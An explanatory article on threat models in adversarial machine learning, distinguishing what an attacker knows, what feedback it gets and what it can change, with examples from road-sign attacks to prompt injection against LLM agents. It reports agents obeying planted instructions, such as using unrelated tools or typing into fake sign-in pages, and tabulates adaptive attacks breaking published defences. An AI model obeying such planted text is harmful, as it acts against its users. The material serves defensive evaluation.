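# Threat models in adversarial machine learning where the attacker only influences what the system observes

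## What a threat model states, and what white-box and black-box leave out

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and how to defend against them. Some attacks involve breaking into a computer, but many do not. For example, an attacker might put tape on a road sign or publish a web page that an AI assistant will later read, and the target system takes in the altered material during its ordinary work. The target system is the deployed AI system under attack, including the model and the software and sensors around it.

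A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows, can learn by trying, and can change. Any claim that a system is secure depends on a threat model, because a defence that holds against one attacker may fail against another who knows more or can change more. Researchers often shorten the threat model to a single label, either white-box, where the attacker knows the model's internals, or black-box, where the attacker doesn't know them but can usually submit inputs and see outputs. These labels mostly describe the attacker's information and don't specify what the attacker can change.

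### Trained models and the attacks on them

A trained model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. After that, the parameters usually stay fixed, and the model computes outputs for new inputs.

The model is only one stage of a working system. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in their survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), described a pipeline that starts in the physical world. Sensors or data stores supply raw data, software processes it, the model produces an output, and another component or a person acts on that output. In a self-driving car, the camera records an image, the model labels part of it as a stop sign, and the car brakes.

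An attacker can poison a model during training by tampering with the training data or the model itself. After deployment, an attacker can change an input so that the model gets it wrong. This is called evasion, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. The change is often too small for a person to notice.

Researchers usually write the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem. Given an input *x* that the model *f* classifies correctly, find a small change *r* such that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *t*, where *t* is a wrong label of the attacker's choosing and *x* + *r* is still a valid input. A fast approximate method, the fast gradient sign method, drops the choice of *t* and only tries to cause an error:

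*x\** = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here *θ* stands for the parameters, *y* for the correct label and *J* for the function measuring the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows whether raising or lowering each input value increases the error, and the method changes each value by *ε* in that direction. Papernot and colleagues reported that a model with near state-of-the-art accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, misclassified 89.4% of the images made this way.

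The attacker needs *θ* to compute the gradient, so the method assumes full knowledge of the model. It also assumes that the attacker can set every pixel separately, which is an assumption about ability rather than knowledge. An attacker who can only put tape on objects in the street may know *θ* perfectly and still be unable to adjust individual pixels by two per cent.

### Notation for an attacker outside the system

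A few symbols keep the two assumptions apart. Let *w* be the state of the world around the system: the road, the weather, the other cars, or, for a software assistant, the user's request and the documents it will fetch. Let *u* be the attacker's action. It comes from the influence set *U*, which contains every change to the target's observations that the attacker is able to make, including no change at all. The system then receives an observation

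*o* = *h*(*w*, *u*)

where *h* stands for whatever turns the world into data, such as a lens and an image sensor, or a program that downloads pages. The model turns the observation into a decision:

*a* = *f*(*o*)

Suppose *L*(*a*) measures the harm that follows from a decision. For a given state of the world, the most harm that any attacker with influence set *U* can do through the input is

max over *u* in *U* of *L*(*f*(*h*(*w*, *u*)))

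This expression leaves out the attacker's knowledge of *f* and experience with it, though both affect how close the attacker comes to the maximum. An attacker who knows *f* can search *U* by calculation, one who can watch *f* respond can search by trial and error, and one with neither advantage has to guess. But if *U* contains nothing harmful, no amount of knowledge helps. Most attackers also have to commit to *u* before they know *w* (someone who tapes a sign can't choose the light or the angle of approach), so even complete knowledge of *f* may not be enough to reach the maximum.

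A threat model therefore has to state separately what the attacker knows about *f*, what feedback the attacker gets from *f*, and what the attacker can change through *u*. Feedback is anything the attacker learns about how the target responded to an input, such as a probability, a label or the sight of a car braking.

Take a car whose camera reads speed-limit signs, and four people who would like it to misread one.

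| Attacker | Knowledge of *f* | Feedback from *f* | Influence | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former engineer with a copy of the model and a roll of tape | Complete | Unlimited, on the copy | The surface of one sign | White-box |
| Former engineer with the same copy and hidden access to the car's image feed | Complete | Unlimited, on the copy | Every pixel of every frame | White-box |
| Owner of the same type of car, with tape | None of the internals | The speed limit shown on the dashboard | The surface of one sign | Black-box |
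| Passer-by with tape who never sees a car react | None | None | The surface of one sign | No-box, or sometimes black-box |

The two engineers have the same label, even though one of them can do far more than the other. Labels also differ among the three people with tape, who all have the same influence set. ("No-box" means that the attacker does not know the model's internals and cannot query it before attacking.) A reader who learns only that an attack on the car was "white-box" cannot tell whether the attacker needed tape or had to break in.

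In their table of the attacks known in 2016, Papernot and colleagues already gave the attacker's access to the model's input its own column, separate from white-box and black-box. The entry "through pipeline only" described attackers who have to change the scene and rely on the system's own sensors to pass the change to the model. Such attackers appeared under both white-box and black-box. The only black-box work with this entry showed that a classifier still misclassified adversarial images after they had been printed and photographed.

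### Compromise and the input-only attacker

The engineer with access to the image feed is now acting on the car instead of the scene. Compromise means unauthorised control of part of the target system itself, whether that is *f*, the trusted parts of *o*, or the machinery between them. An attacker who replaces the model's weights controls *f*. The trusted parts of *o* are those the designer expects only authorised parties to write, such as the car's stored map or the operator's standing instructions to an AI assistant. The machinery includes the camera's software and the link that carries images to the model.

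An input-only attacker can affect the target only through content or events that the target observes in normal operation. The attacker chooses *u* but cannot change *f* and *h*, the functions the designer built.

Whether an attacker is input-only depends on what they control, whereas "white-box" describes what they know. The engineer who puts tape on the sign knows every weight in the model from a stolen copy of *f*, but is still an input-only attacker because that copy gives no control over the one in the car. The distinction also doesn't indicate how severe an attack is. Tape on a sign could cause a crash, while a compromised camera might only blur a picture.

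Poisoning fits this scheme less well. Someone can alter *f* without breaking into any system by publishing a page that a developer later collects as training data. The term "input-only attacker" covers deployment, where *f* already exists and the attacker manipulates what it receives. The separation between training and deployment is weaker for systems that keep learning from their surroundings while they run, which Papernot and colleagues noted often makes poisoning easier. The same *u* can then mislead the current model and also help retrain it.

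### How the standard labels are defined

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out a common vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They sort attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life when the attack happens. The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe the attacker's knowledge.

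Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the machine learning system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings that developers choose before training). The definition includes adaptive attackers, who design an attack with the target's defence in mind. Vassilev and colleagues call these assumptions very strong, and say the main reason for making them is to test a system against "worst-case adversaries".

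A black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system. The attacker "might have query access" but knows nothing else about how the developers trained the model. Grey-box covers the range between black-box and white-box. A grey-box attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data. Others have data resembling the training set or know which features the system extracts from its raw input.

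The word "might" in the black-box definition leaves room for a passer-by who never sees a car react. But in the same taxonomy's discussion of black-box evasion, the attacker submits samples to the model and gets back either confidence scores or only labels, and the main difficulty is keeping the number of queries low. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000, but 1,000 tries is far too many for someone with one sign and one night to tape it.

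Other papers define a black-box attacker as one who can query the model. In *Divided We Fall* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, black-box attackers can only supply inputs and receive the corresponding outputs. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) gives the black-box attacker an access token for the model's programming interface, obtained as a legitimate user. Under either definition, the passer-by is weaker than a black-box attacker. The meaning of "white-box" has also shifted. Papernot and colleagues used the term in 2016 for an attacker with "some information" about the model or its original training data, which the NIST scheme would often call grey-box.

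So the labels are imprecise even on the two questions they address. Two surveys from 2026 separate knowledge from feedback. *SoK* (2026), on privacy attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its own outputs, objects that "black-box" and "white-box" merge these two dimensions into one. Its example is a service that hides its parameters but returns gradients along with its answers. Calling this service black-box understates what the attacker receives, while calling it white-box wrongly implies access to the parameters. The survey replaces the label with six entries: the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model, the form of the output, access to explanations, auxiliary data, and the query budget together with how far the attacker can adapt the queries. The other survey, *SoK* (2026) on attackers who collude, lists knowledge of the model separately from interaction with it. The levels of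 interaction are no queries, a single query, a fixed number *k*, and unlimited queries. An attacker trying to get malware past a classifier on the victim's own machine, for example, has a single query.

Both surveys sharpen the account of what the attacker learns. Neither scale describes tape on a sign.

### Works that state the influence set

Some recent papers do specify what the attacker can change. *JevBreak* (2026) studies AI models that decide cases from written records. Its attacker is the subject of the decision or anyone else able to write into the evidence, such as the person who filed a complaint, drafted a contract clause or submitted a change to a program. The attacker appends text to one field of the record but changes nothing else in it, and cannot alter the question, the list of possible answers or the operator's instructions. In the notation above, *U* is the set of strings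 that the attacker might append to that field. The attacker's goal is to make the model give one particular wrong answer, chosen in advance. The paper treats this as a test of control over the decision, which an ordinary error rate would not measure.

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the attacker targets models that take in both images and text by putting a sign, a poster or an everyday object carrying written instructions where the system's camera will see it. The threat model lists control of the environment, knowledge of the system and query access separately. The attacker can choose and place the object freely, and knows at most some public information about the system, such as the model's name. The attacker has no query access, and can neither test the device nor see what its users ask of it. Users' requests are part of *w*, so this attacker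 lacks knowledge of part of the world as well as of *f*.

Both attackers lack access to the model's internals, and both write something that the target will read, but they differ in the feedback they get. The attacker in *JevBreak* pays for each query, sees the model's answer and a probability for each option, and can then revise the wording. The attacker with the poster has to get it right without seeing how the model responds. "Black-box" would describe either attacker, but success by the first is weak evidence that the second would succeed.

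Risk assessment can also separate what an attacker can influence from what the attacker knows. *FRAME* (2025), a method for scoring threats to machine learning systems, has separate items for how easily an attacker could manipulate the model's inputs digitally and how easily the attacker could do so physically, for instance by placing an object in front of a sensor. Another item covers how much the attacker knows about the model's design and deployment. An assessor can thus record that a roadside camera is easy to influence and hard to study, which no position on the scale from black-box to white-box would express.

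### NIST's list of capabilities

The NIST taxonomy does cover what attackers can change, in its lists of attacker capabilities. It lists six for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) and four for generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), with three appearing on both lists. The last column of the table below relates each capability to the notation.

| Capability | Predictive AI | Generative AI | What it means | Where it acts |
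|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Yes | Yes | Inserting or modifying training samples | The data that shape *f* |
| Model control | Yes | Yes | Changing the model's parameters | *f* |
| Source code control | Yes | | Modifying the code of the learning algorithm, including third-party libraries | The process that produces *f* |
| Label limit | Yes | | A restriction: the attacker cannot set the labels of training samples | The data that shape *f* |
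| Testing data control | Yes | | Altering the samples that a deployed model receives | *o*, directly or through *u* |
| Query access | Yes | Yes | Submitting inputs and receiving outputs | Feedback, and *o* for the attacker's own queries |
| Resource control | | Yes | Modifying material that the model takes in while running | *o*, usually through *u* |

Testing data control, the entry that covers evasion, is broad enough to include both editing the car's image feed and putting tape on the sign. The entry mentions perturbations to samples but does not specify where in the pipeline the attacker introduces them, even though that location determines whether the attack requires compromising the system.

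Resource control comes closer to describing an attacker who stays outside. The glossary entry describes an attacker who controls "one or more external resources" that a model consumes at inference time (while it is producing outputs). The main text gives documents and web pages as examples and links the capability to indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that a language-model system will later read on someone else's behalf. But the entry does not specify how much the attacker controls. The owner of a website can rewrite every page, while a customer who leaves a review there controls one paragraph, in a position and format that someone else chose. A system that is safe against the customer could still be vulnerable to the owner. *JevBreak* specifies the attacker's control more precisely, as a single field.

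### MITRE ATLAS and "access" to the surroundings

Security teams also describe attackers using *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gathering information or stealing data. One tactic, "AI Model Access", ranges in version 2026.07 from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical environment where the system collects its data.

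Four techniques make up that range. "Full AI Model Access" is the white-box case, where the attacker has the model's architecture, parameters and set of classes. "AI Model Inference API Access" means sending inputs to the model through its programming interface. With "AI-Enabled Product or Service", the attacker uses a product that contains a model and may pick up details from logs or metadata. "Physical Environment Access" applies when a model uses data from the real world, so the attacker can influence the model "through access to wherever the data is being collected".

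ATLAS thus classifies control of the surroundings as a form of access to the model. The four cases are grouped together because each gives the attacker some channel to the model, but the channels carry different things. The entry for the programming interface lists three uses, which are getting information, preparing an attack, and introducing data into the target. These correspond fairly well to knowledge, feedback and influence, and an interface provides all three, which may be why the single word "access" came to cover them. Someone who tapes a sign on a street corner gains only influence. In ATLAS's terms, that person has a form of model access without having learned anything about the model or received any output from it.

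ATLAS places indirect prompt injection under "Execution", a tactic it describes in terms of running malicious code. It puts a taped sign and a web page with hidden instructions under different tactics, although both are content that the target observes in normal operation. An analyst looking for everything an input-only attacker could do has to collect entries from several parts of the catalogue.

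ATLAS is clearer about preparation. Its "Verify Attack" technique describes an attacker who tests an attack through an API or on an offline copy of the model, then carries it out later in the physical environment. Staging access, which is used to prepare an attack, is therefore separate from access to the deployed system. The former engineer with the tape has full staging access but may never touch the car. An attacker who can't stage an attack on the real model can still build it on a similar model and hope it also works on the real one, which is known as a transfer attack.

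### Two places to begin

Researchers disagree about which part of a threat model a defender should settle first. Some say the defender should assume the attacker knows the whole system, including its defences, and test what the worst available input would do. Knowledge and feedback are then no longer variables, and the results don't depend on keeping anything secret. Others say the defender should first work out who can place what in front of the deployed system, and only then ask what those people could know or try. The influence set then comes from the deployment site, and the defender has to estimate the attacker's knowledge.

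## The case for assuming the attacker knows the whole system

Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an opponent will find out how a cipher works. Many researchers in adversarial machine learning have adopted this assumption. They justify it by the difficulty of keeping a design secret, a short logical argument, and the many defences that failed once attackers took them into account.

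### Kerckhoffs's principle

In an 1883 article on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher system. In the English version given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the second requirement is that the system needs no secrecy and "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Only the key, a short value that sets the cipher for the correspondents' own messages, therefore has to stay secret. The third requirement is that the correspondents can easily change the key.

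Kerckhoffs reasoned that an army's codebook passes through many hands and that the enemy might capture a copy in any battle. Replacing a lost codebook means writing and distributing another, which is harder than agreeing on a new key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas concludes more generally that every secret in a security system is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace.

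A trained model is more like a codebook than a cryptographic key because it is hard to replace. If its parameters leak, the developer can't make them secret again and has to train a different model. Even that may not help much, because attacks developed against one model often work against others with different architectures and training data.

### The principle applied to machine learning

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the standard statement of this view for machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against adversarial examples. They say every threat model should grant the attacker complete knowledge of how the defence works. This includes black-box threat models, where the attacker may lack the parameters but still knows the algorithm.

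The guide allows a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each input qualify, as long as the attacker is assumed to know their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

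The assumption is also useful outside security, for judging whether a system will fail by chance. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so random testing can hardly tell this system from one that never fails. A determined attacker searches for the failure directly. Carlini and colleagues argue that if such an attacker can't find one, that is strong evidence that chance won't produce one either.

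NIST is interested in worst-case adversaries for the same reason, not because it is predicting who will attack. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks "the most practical" because they use only the interfaces open to ordinary users, but still recommend testing defences against strong adaptive attacks.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Calling a defence robust means claiming that no attack works against it, and attacks that predate the defence are poor evidence for that claim. Real attackers see the defence, or at least its effects, and then change their approach. Assuming full knowledge is also practical, because a defender can only guess what outsiders know today, and they may know more next year, but the defender can always give testers full details of the system.

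### The containment argument

The logical argument uses the three parts of the threat model: what the attacker knows (*K*), the feedback available, including the number of tries (*F*), and the influence set (*U*). A system holds against an attacker if no strategy open to that attacker causes more harm than the defender can tolerate.

1. Suppose the system holds against an attacker with *K*, *F* and *U*.
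2. Take a weaker attacker with *K′*, *F′* and *U′*, each contained in its counterpart.
3. The stronger attacker can copy anything the weaker one might do, by ignoring the extra knowledge and feedback and choosing only from *U′*.
4. The stronger attacker's best strategy is therefore at least as harmful as the weaker attacker's best strategy.
5. The system keeps the stronger attacker's harm within the limit, so it also holds against the weaker one.

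If *H* is the harm done by an attacker's best strategy, this amounts to

*H*(*K′*, *F′*, *U′*) ≤ *H*(*K*, *F*, *U*) whenever *K′* ⊆ *K*, *F′* ⊆ *F* and *U′* ⊆ *U*

This is why Carlini and colleagues can write that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness "but not the other way around". One demanding test covers every weaker attacker, including those nobody has thought of. For image classifiers, they write the quantity to be measured as

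E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over *x′* with *D*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) ]

where *D* measures the distance between two images, *L* is the model's error and E is the average over images *x* with correct labels *y*. Neither *K* nor *F* appears, because the maximum already assumes that the attacker finds the worst input. The influence set does appear: it is every image within a distance *ε* of the original.

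Establishing the premise is harder than drawing the conclusion. Testing reveals only the attacks that the testers find, so it can give a lower limit on the size of *H* but not an upper limit. A mathematical proof can give an upper limit, but the proofs available in 2019 generally covered only small changes to a specific set of examples, with no guarantee for any other input.

### When a stronger attacker seems to do worse

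Some papers report that a defence is more robust against a strictly more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) named this "hardness inversion" in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. For example, a model may appear to resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones, or appear more accurate against an attacker who will accept any error than against one who needs a particular error.

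If a stronger attacker does worse than a weaker one in a test, the result can't be a true measure of the defence, because the stronger attacker could have copied the weaker one and done at least as well. The testers must have missed the stronger attacker's best attack.

Gradient masking is a common reason that a defence appears more robust than it is. White-box attacks usually follow the model's gradient towards a harmful input, and some defences make the gradient useless without removing the harmful inputs. The search then stalls, so the measured robustness goes up, but an attacker who ignores the gradient and uses only the model's outputs can still succeed.

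Carlini and colleagues turned this reasoning into routine checks. An attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single step, and a larger *ε* should never lower the success rate. White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks on nearly every input as well as on average. Any defence must also fail when the attacker may change each pixel by half its range, because the attacker can then turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, and no classifier can do better than guess on that.

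*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies this assumption to Progent, a defence that checks each action of an AI agent (a language-model system that acts through software tools) against a set of rules outside the model. Progent cut the success rate of a standard set of injection attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written by hand with knowledge of Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

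An attacker who knows about Progent could have used the standard attacks, so 2.6% can't be the limit of what that attacker can do. Either the hand-written attack was weak or the difference is noise. Narisetty and colleagues describe the result as a single small data point, from a weak model and one attack template, and leave stronger optimised attacks as an open question.

### The record of broken defences

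The containment argument is more pressing because defences that passed easy tests have mostly failed harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had together shown by July 2018 that 18 published defences against adversarial examples were less robust than first reported. Seven years later, Vassilev and colleagues still described a history of defences being tested against weak attackers and then broken by stronger ones.

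Adaptive attacks also work against many defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get a model to break its developer's rules). Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

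| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI | Above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| | Model Armor | Above 90% |
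| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| | MELON | 95% |

The rows come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The relevant comparison is with fixed attacks on the same defence. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of attacks, and fixed attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time.

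Tests of MELON offer a rare direct measure of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. Attackers who didn't know how it worked succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for attackers who had full knowledge of the paper and the code. The defence was therefore already failing without that 19-point increase. But the attackers without this knowledge could still try many inputs and see the results, so a good part of their success came from feedback. The 2025 results are very strong evidence against testing with fixed attacks, but weaker evidence about an attacker who gets one try and never sees the outcome.

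### Results from 2026

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks has persisted. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate, averaged over the defences tested on one small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) reports that his own detector caught 19 of 20 injections, but none of 20 once the attacker took into account how it worked.

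Munirathinam also reports that a combination of detectors caught all 20 inputs that had evaded another of his detectors. But the attacker had designed those inputs to evade that single detector, and the combination has not been tested against an attack designed to evade it.

The choice of attacker matters more now that the largest models have become much harder to attack. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time on attacks reused from a public competition between human testers. The Google DeepMind team then ran its own automated attacker against seven models in 100 scenarios, where the attacker planted text to make the model use a tool unrelated to the user's request. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 87% of scenarios when the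 attacker had 150 tries and in 66% when it had up to 320. No other model resisted in more than 10% of scenarios when the attacker had up to 320 tries.

When weaker Gemini models played the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for the first 150 tries, so a tester who stopped there would have seen a perfect score. Letting one of those weaker attackers read the target's reasoning lowered Gemini 4 Argon's resistance from 100% to 92% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 73% to 61%, as we would expect from the containment argument.

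These figures measure whether a model follows planted instructions, which isn't quite the same as measuring harm. The requested actions were mostly harmless in themselves, and the team had switched off the protections that run outside the Gemini models themselves.

Some defences have survived. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker used more than 20,000 attacks to try to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Progent's rules also sit outside the model. Defences of this kind may limit *L*, the harm that follows, even when the attacker fools *f*. The evidence for them is promising but thin, and the 18 defences broken by 2018 had also looked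 promising.

### What a failed test leaves open

If a system withstands a strong attacker, it also withstands any weaker attacker whose options are all available to the strong one. But a system that fails against an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited tries might still withstand an attacker who doesn't know the system and has only one try.

Results against stronger and weaker attackers can differ greatly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against its model Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A defender whose attackers get only one attempt would greatly overestimate the risk by relying on the last figure. Nearly every defence in the record also failed its hardest test, so there is often no guarantee against the strongest attackers that could extend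 to weaker ones.

Supporters of the full-knowledge assumption can reply, with good reason, that a failed test shows that *U* contains a harmful input, so the system is safe only as long as nobody finds it. By Kerckhoffs's standard, that input is a poor secret, because the defender can't replace it without changing the system, and attackers who can query the system may be able to extract it. A defender can reasonably accept this risk for a while, but should do so knowingly.

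### The tested influence set must contain the real one

The argument's more serious limit is that it requires *U′* ⊆ *U*. If the real attacker can do something that the tested attacker couldn't, the third step fails and the conclusion doesn't follow, however much the tested attacker knew.

Much of the research on images lets the attacker change every pixel by only a tiny amount, typically up to 8/255, or about 3% of the pixel's range. Black tape on a white part of a sign changes the pixels there by nearly their whole range, so a proof that no change of up to 3% can fool the classifier gives no guarantee against tape.

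Gilmer and colleagues, who classify attackers by what they can change, point out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it down. None of these attacks requires knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign down defeats the classifier in any light and from any angle. Even an innocent change can fall outside the set of changes a defense is tested against. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it counts as a large change under the usual distance measures.

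Carlini and colleagues accept most of this. They call the small-change threat model "highly limited" and agree that robustness to small changes doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks. But they also say that a model that fails on small changes will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic conditions. This claim has support when the attacker can upload image files, because that attacker can make all the small changes and many others. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who can only put tape on objects, because tape can't add faint noise to every pixel of a camera's image. Tape can also make large changes that the small-change threat model excludes, so results under one threat model don't establish results under the other. The claim may still be true for the attacker with tape, but testing it requires experiments with real objects.

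A convention in the field makes the limit easy to overlook. Carlini and colleagues ask anyone attacking a defence to stay within the threat model its designers stated. If the designers claimed robustness only to changes below a certain size, a larger change doesn't count as breaking the defence. This is fair to the designers and keeps their claims testable, but it also means that calling a defence "unbroken" says only that no one has broken it within the influence set its designers chose.

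### Full knowledge with narrow influence

Kerckhoffs's principle is about what the enemy knows and does not grant the enemy any particular power to act. An evaluation can therefore assume the attacker knows everything about a defence and still restrict the attacker to changes that are possible at the deployment site.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, did almost exactly this for AI agents that browse the web. Their attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, though not its weights, and can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. But the attacker controls only a pop-up on a page the agent visits and the page that the pop-up opens, and cannot change the user's task, the agent's instructions or the defence. Attacks still got the agent to complete the attacker's goal, such as typing into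 a fake sign-in page, about 92% of the time on average across 10 defence configurations for one type of agent and 11 for another.

Narisetty and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker knows the whole design, including the defence, but controls only content that the system already treats as untrusted.

It is prudent to assume that the attacker already knows the whole system, because a design can leak, a former employee can share it, and a stranger can learn a great deal from published papers and similar models. But learning the design doesn't give an attacker more influence over what the system observes, so the defender has to work out the influence set from the deployment. Assuming too little influence makes a guarantee worthless against the real attacker, while assuming far too much can lead the defender to reject a system over failures that no outsider could cause.

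For the car, a test on these terms would put the testers in the position of the former engineer with the tape.

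## The case for starting from what the attacker can place before the system

Before running that test, the testers have to decide what the engineer may do to the sign, including whether to limit the engineer to tape. Gilmer and colleagues argue that researchers should settle this first, by looking at systems that people have a reason to attack. They found that well over fifty papers on small changes to a model's inputs assumed much the same attacker, and that few discussed a real system at length.

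### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues call the attacker's options the "action space", which is close to the influence set. They distinguish five action spaces by whether the attacker chooses the starting input and what must be true of the finished input. Physical limits, such as having only tape to work with, can further restrict any of them.

| Action space | Starting input | Requirement for the finished input | Case | Status in 2018 |
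|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Not the attacker's choice | A person can't tell it from the original | None found | |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Not the attacker's choice | The original content is still there | Pirated stream of a boxing match | Used by real attackers |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It seems genuine to a person | Hidden command to a voice assistant | Research demonstration |
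| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain kind of content, or still works | Spam and malware | Used by real attackers |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face | Demonstrated by hackers |

People who pirate a pay-per-view match have to get past software that looks for copies of the broadcast. They can crop the picture, add a wide border or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with a worse picture to watch for free. Some spammers have even more freedom because they build the image containing their advertisement from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original.

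The voice assistant case needs more assumptions. Researchers have produced sounds that people can't understand but that devices accept as commands. The attacker only needs this disguise if someone else is in the room, so a thief alone with a stolen phone doesn't need it. Even when someone else is there, a device that confirms the command aloud would reveal the attack.

The limits of the action space therefore depend heavily on the people around the system. The pirate's viewers cooperate with the attacker, while someone listening near a voice assistant might intervene. A researcher who knows every parameter of the model still can't learn from it how these people will behave.

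Gilmer and colleagues ran a small experiment to show what happens when a defence is designed for the wrong action space. They took the leading defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They replaced that limit with the requirement that the digit stay readable. When they altered the background pixels freely, the defended model got every image wrong. A cruder attack, drawing a line across the image at a random angle, took a median of six tries to cause a mistake. It used no information about the model's parameters, architecture or training data.

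### The stop sign and the missing case

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change, and could not find one. Subtlety often helps the attacker, since it gives them deniability and may delay discovery. But an attacker who can't manage a subtle change will usually settle for an obvious one, which a defence that considers only subtle changes doesn't address.

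The stop sign was the most common example in the papers reviewed, even though an attacker can just knock the sign over. Car makers have to prepare for missing signs anyway. Wind blows signs down, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that stays safe in these situations has some protection against the attacker too, even if its classifier hasn't improved. But a classifier that resists faint noise and misses more ordinary signs could make the car more dangerous.

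This is a good argument against treating faint noise as the main threat to cars, but it doesn't make altered signs harmless. Human drivers notice a fallen sign, and somebody eventually reports it. A sign that only machines misread could stay up much longer and affect only automated cars, which may be exactly what the attacker wants. (Researchers have since tried altered signs on real cars.)

Other examples fail because fooling the model wouldn't get the attacker what they want. If a driver alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, a person reviewing the image or a wrongly fined driver challenging the ticket could expose the trick. A spray that overexposes the photograph also stops the reviewer from reading the plate. A forger who gets a cash machine to read a larger amount on a cheque gains little if a bank teller later compares that amount with the image. In both cases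 the attacker has changed *f*'s answer, but the harm *L* depends on what people do with it.

### How often the attacker turns up

An attacker may only need to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs and wait for the model to make a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this attack, and several made it easier by raising the model's error rate on ordinary inputs. They conclude that researchers should assume a defence with a higher error rate makes a system less secure.

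Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, gives a different view in a passage under his own name. He thinks it matters more whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models, and that the choice of defence should depend on how often an attacker is likely to be present.

A short calculation shows how. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs by *c* and raises accuracy on attacked inputs by *g*. If a fraction *p* of inputs comes from attackers and every error costs the same, the defence is worthwhile when

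*p* · *g* > (1 − *p*) · *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*c* + *g*)

For one defence of image classifiers, the paper puts this threshold at 7.1%. The figure comes from tests with a single ten-step attack, and a stronger attack that reduced *g* would raise the threshold. Errors also rarely do equal harm. If an attacker's success can kill someone, the defence may be worth having at a far lower *p*.

### Who moves first

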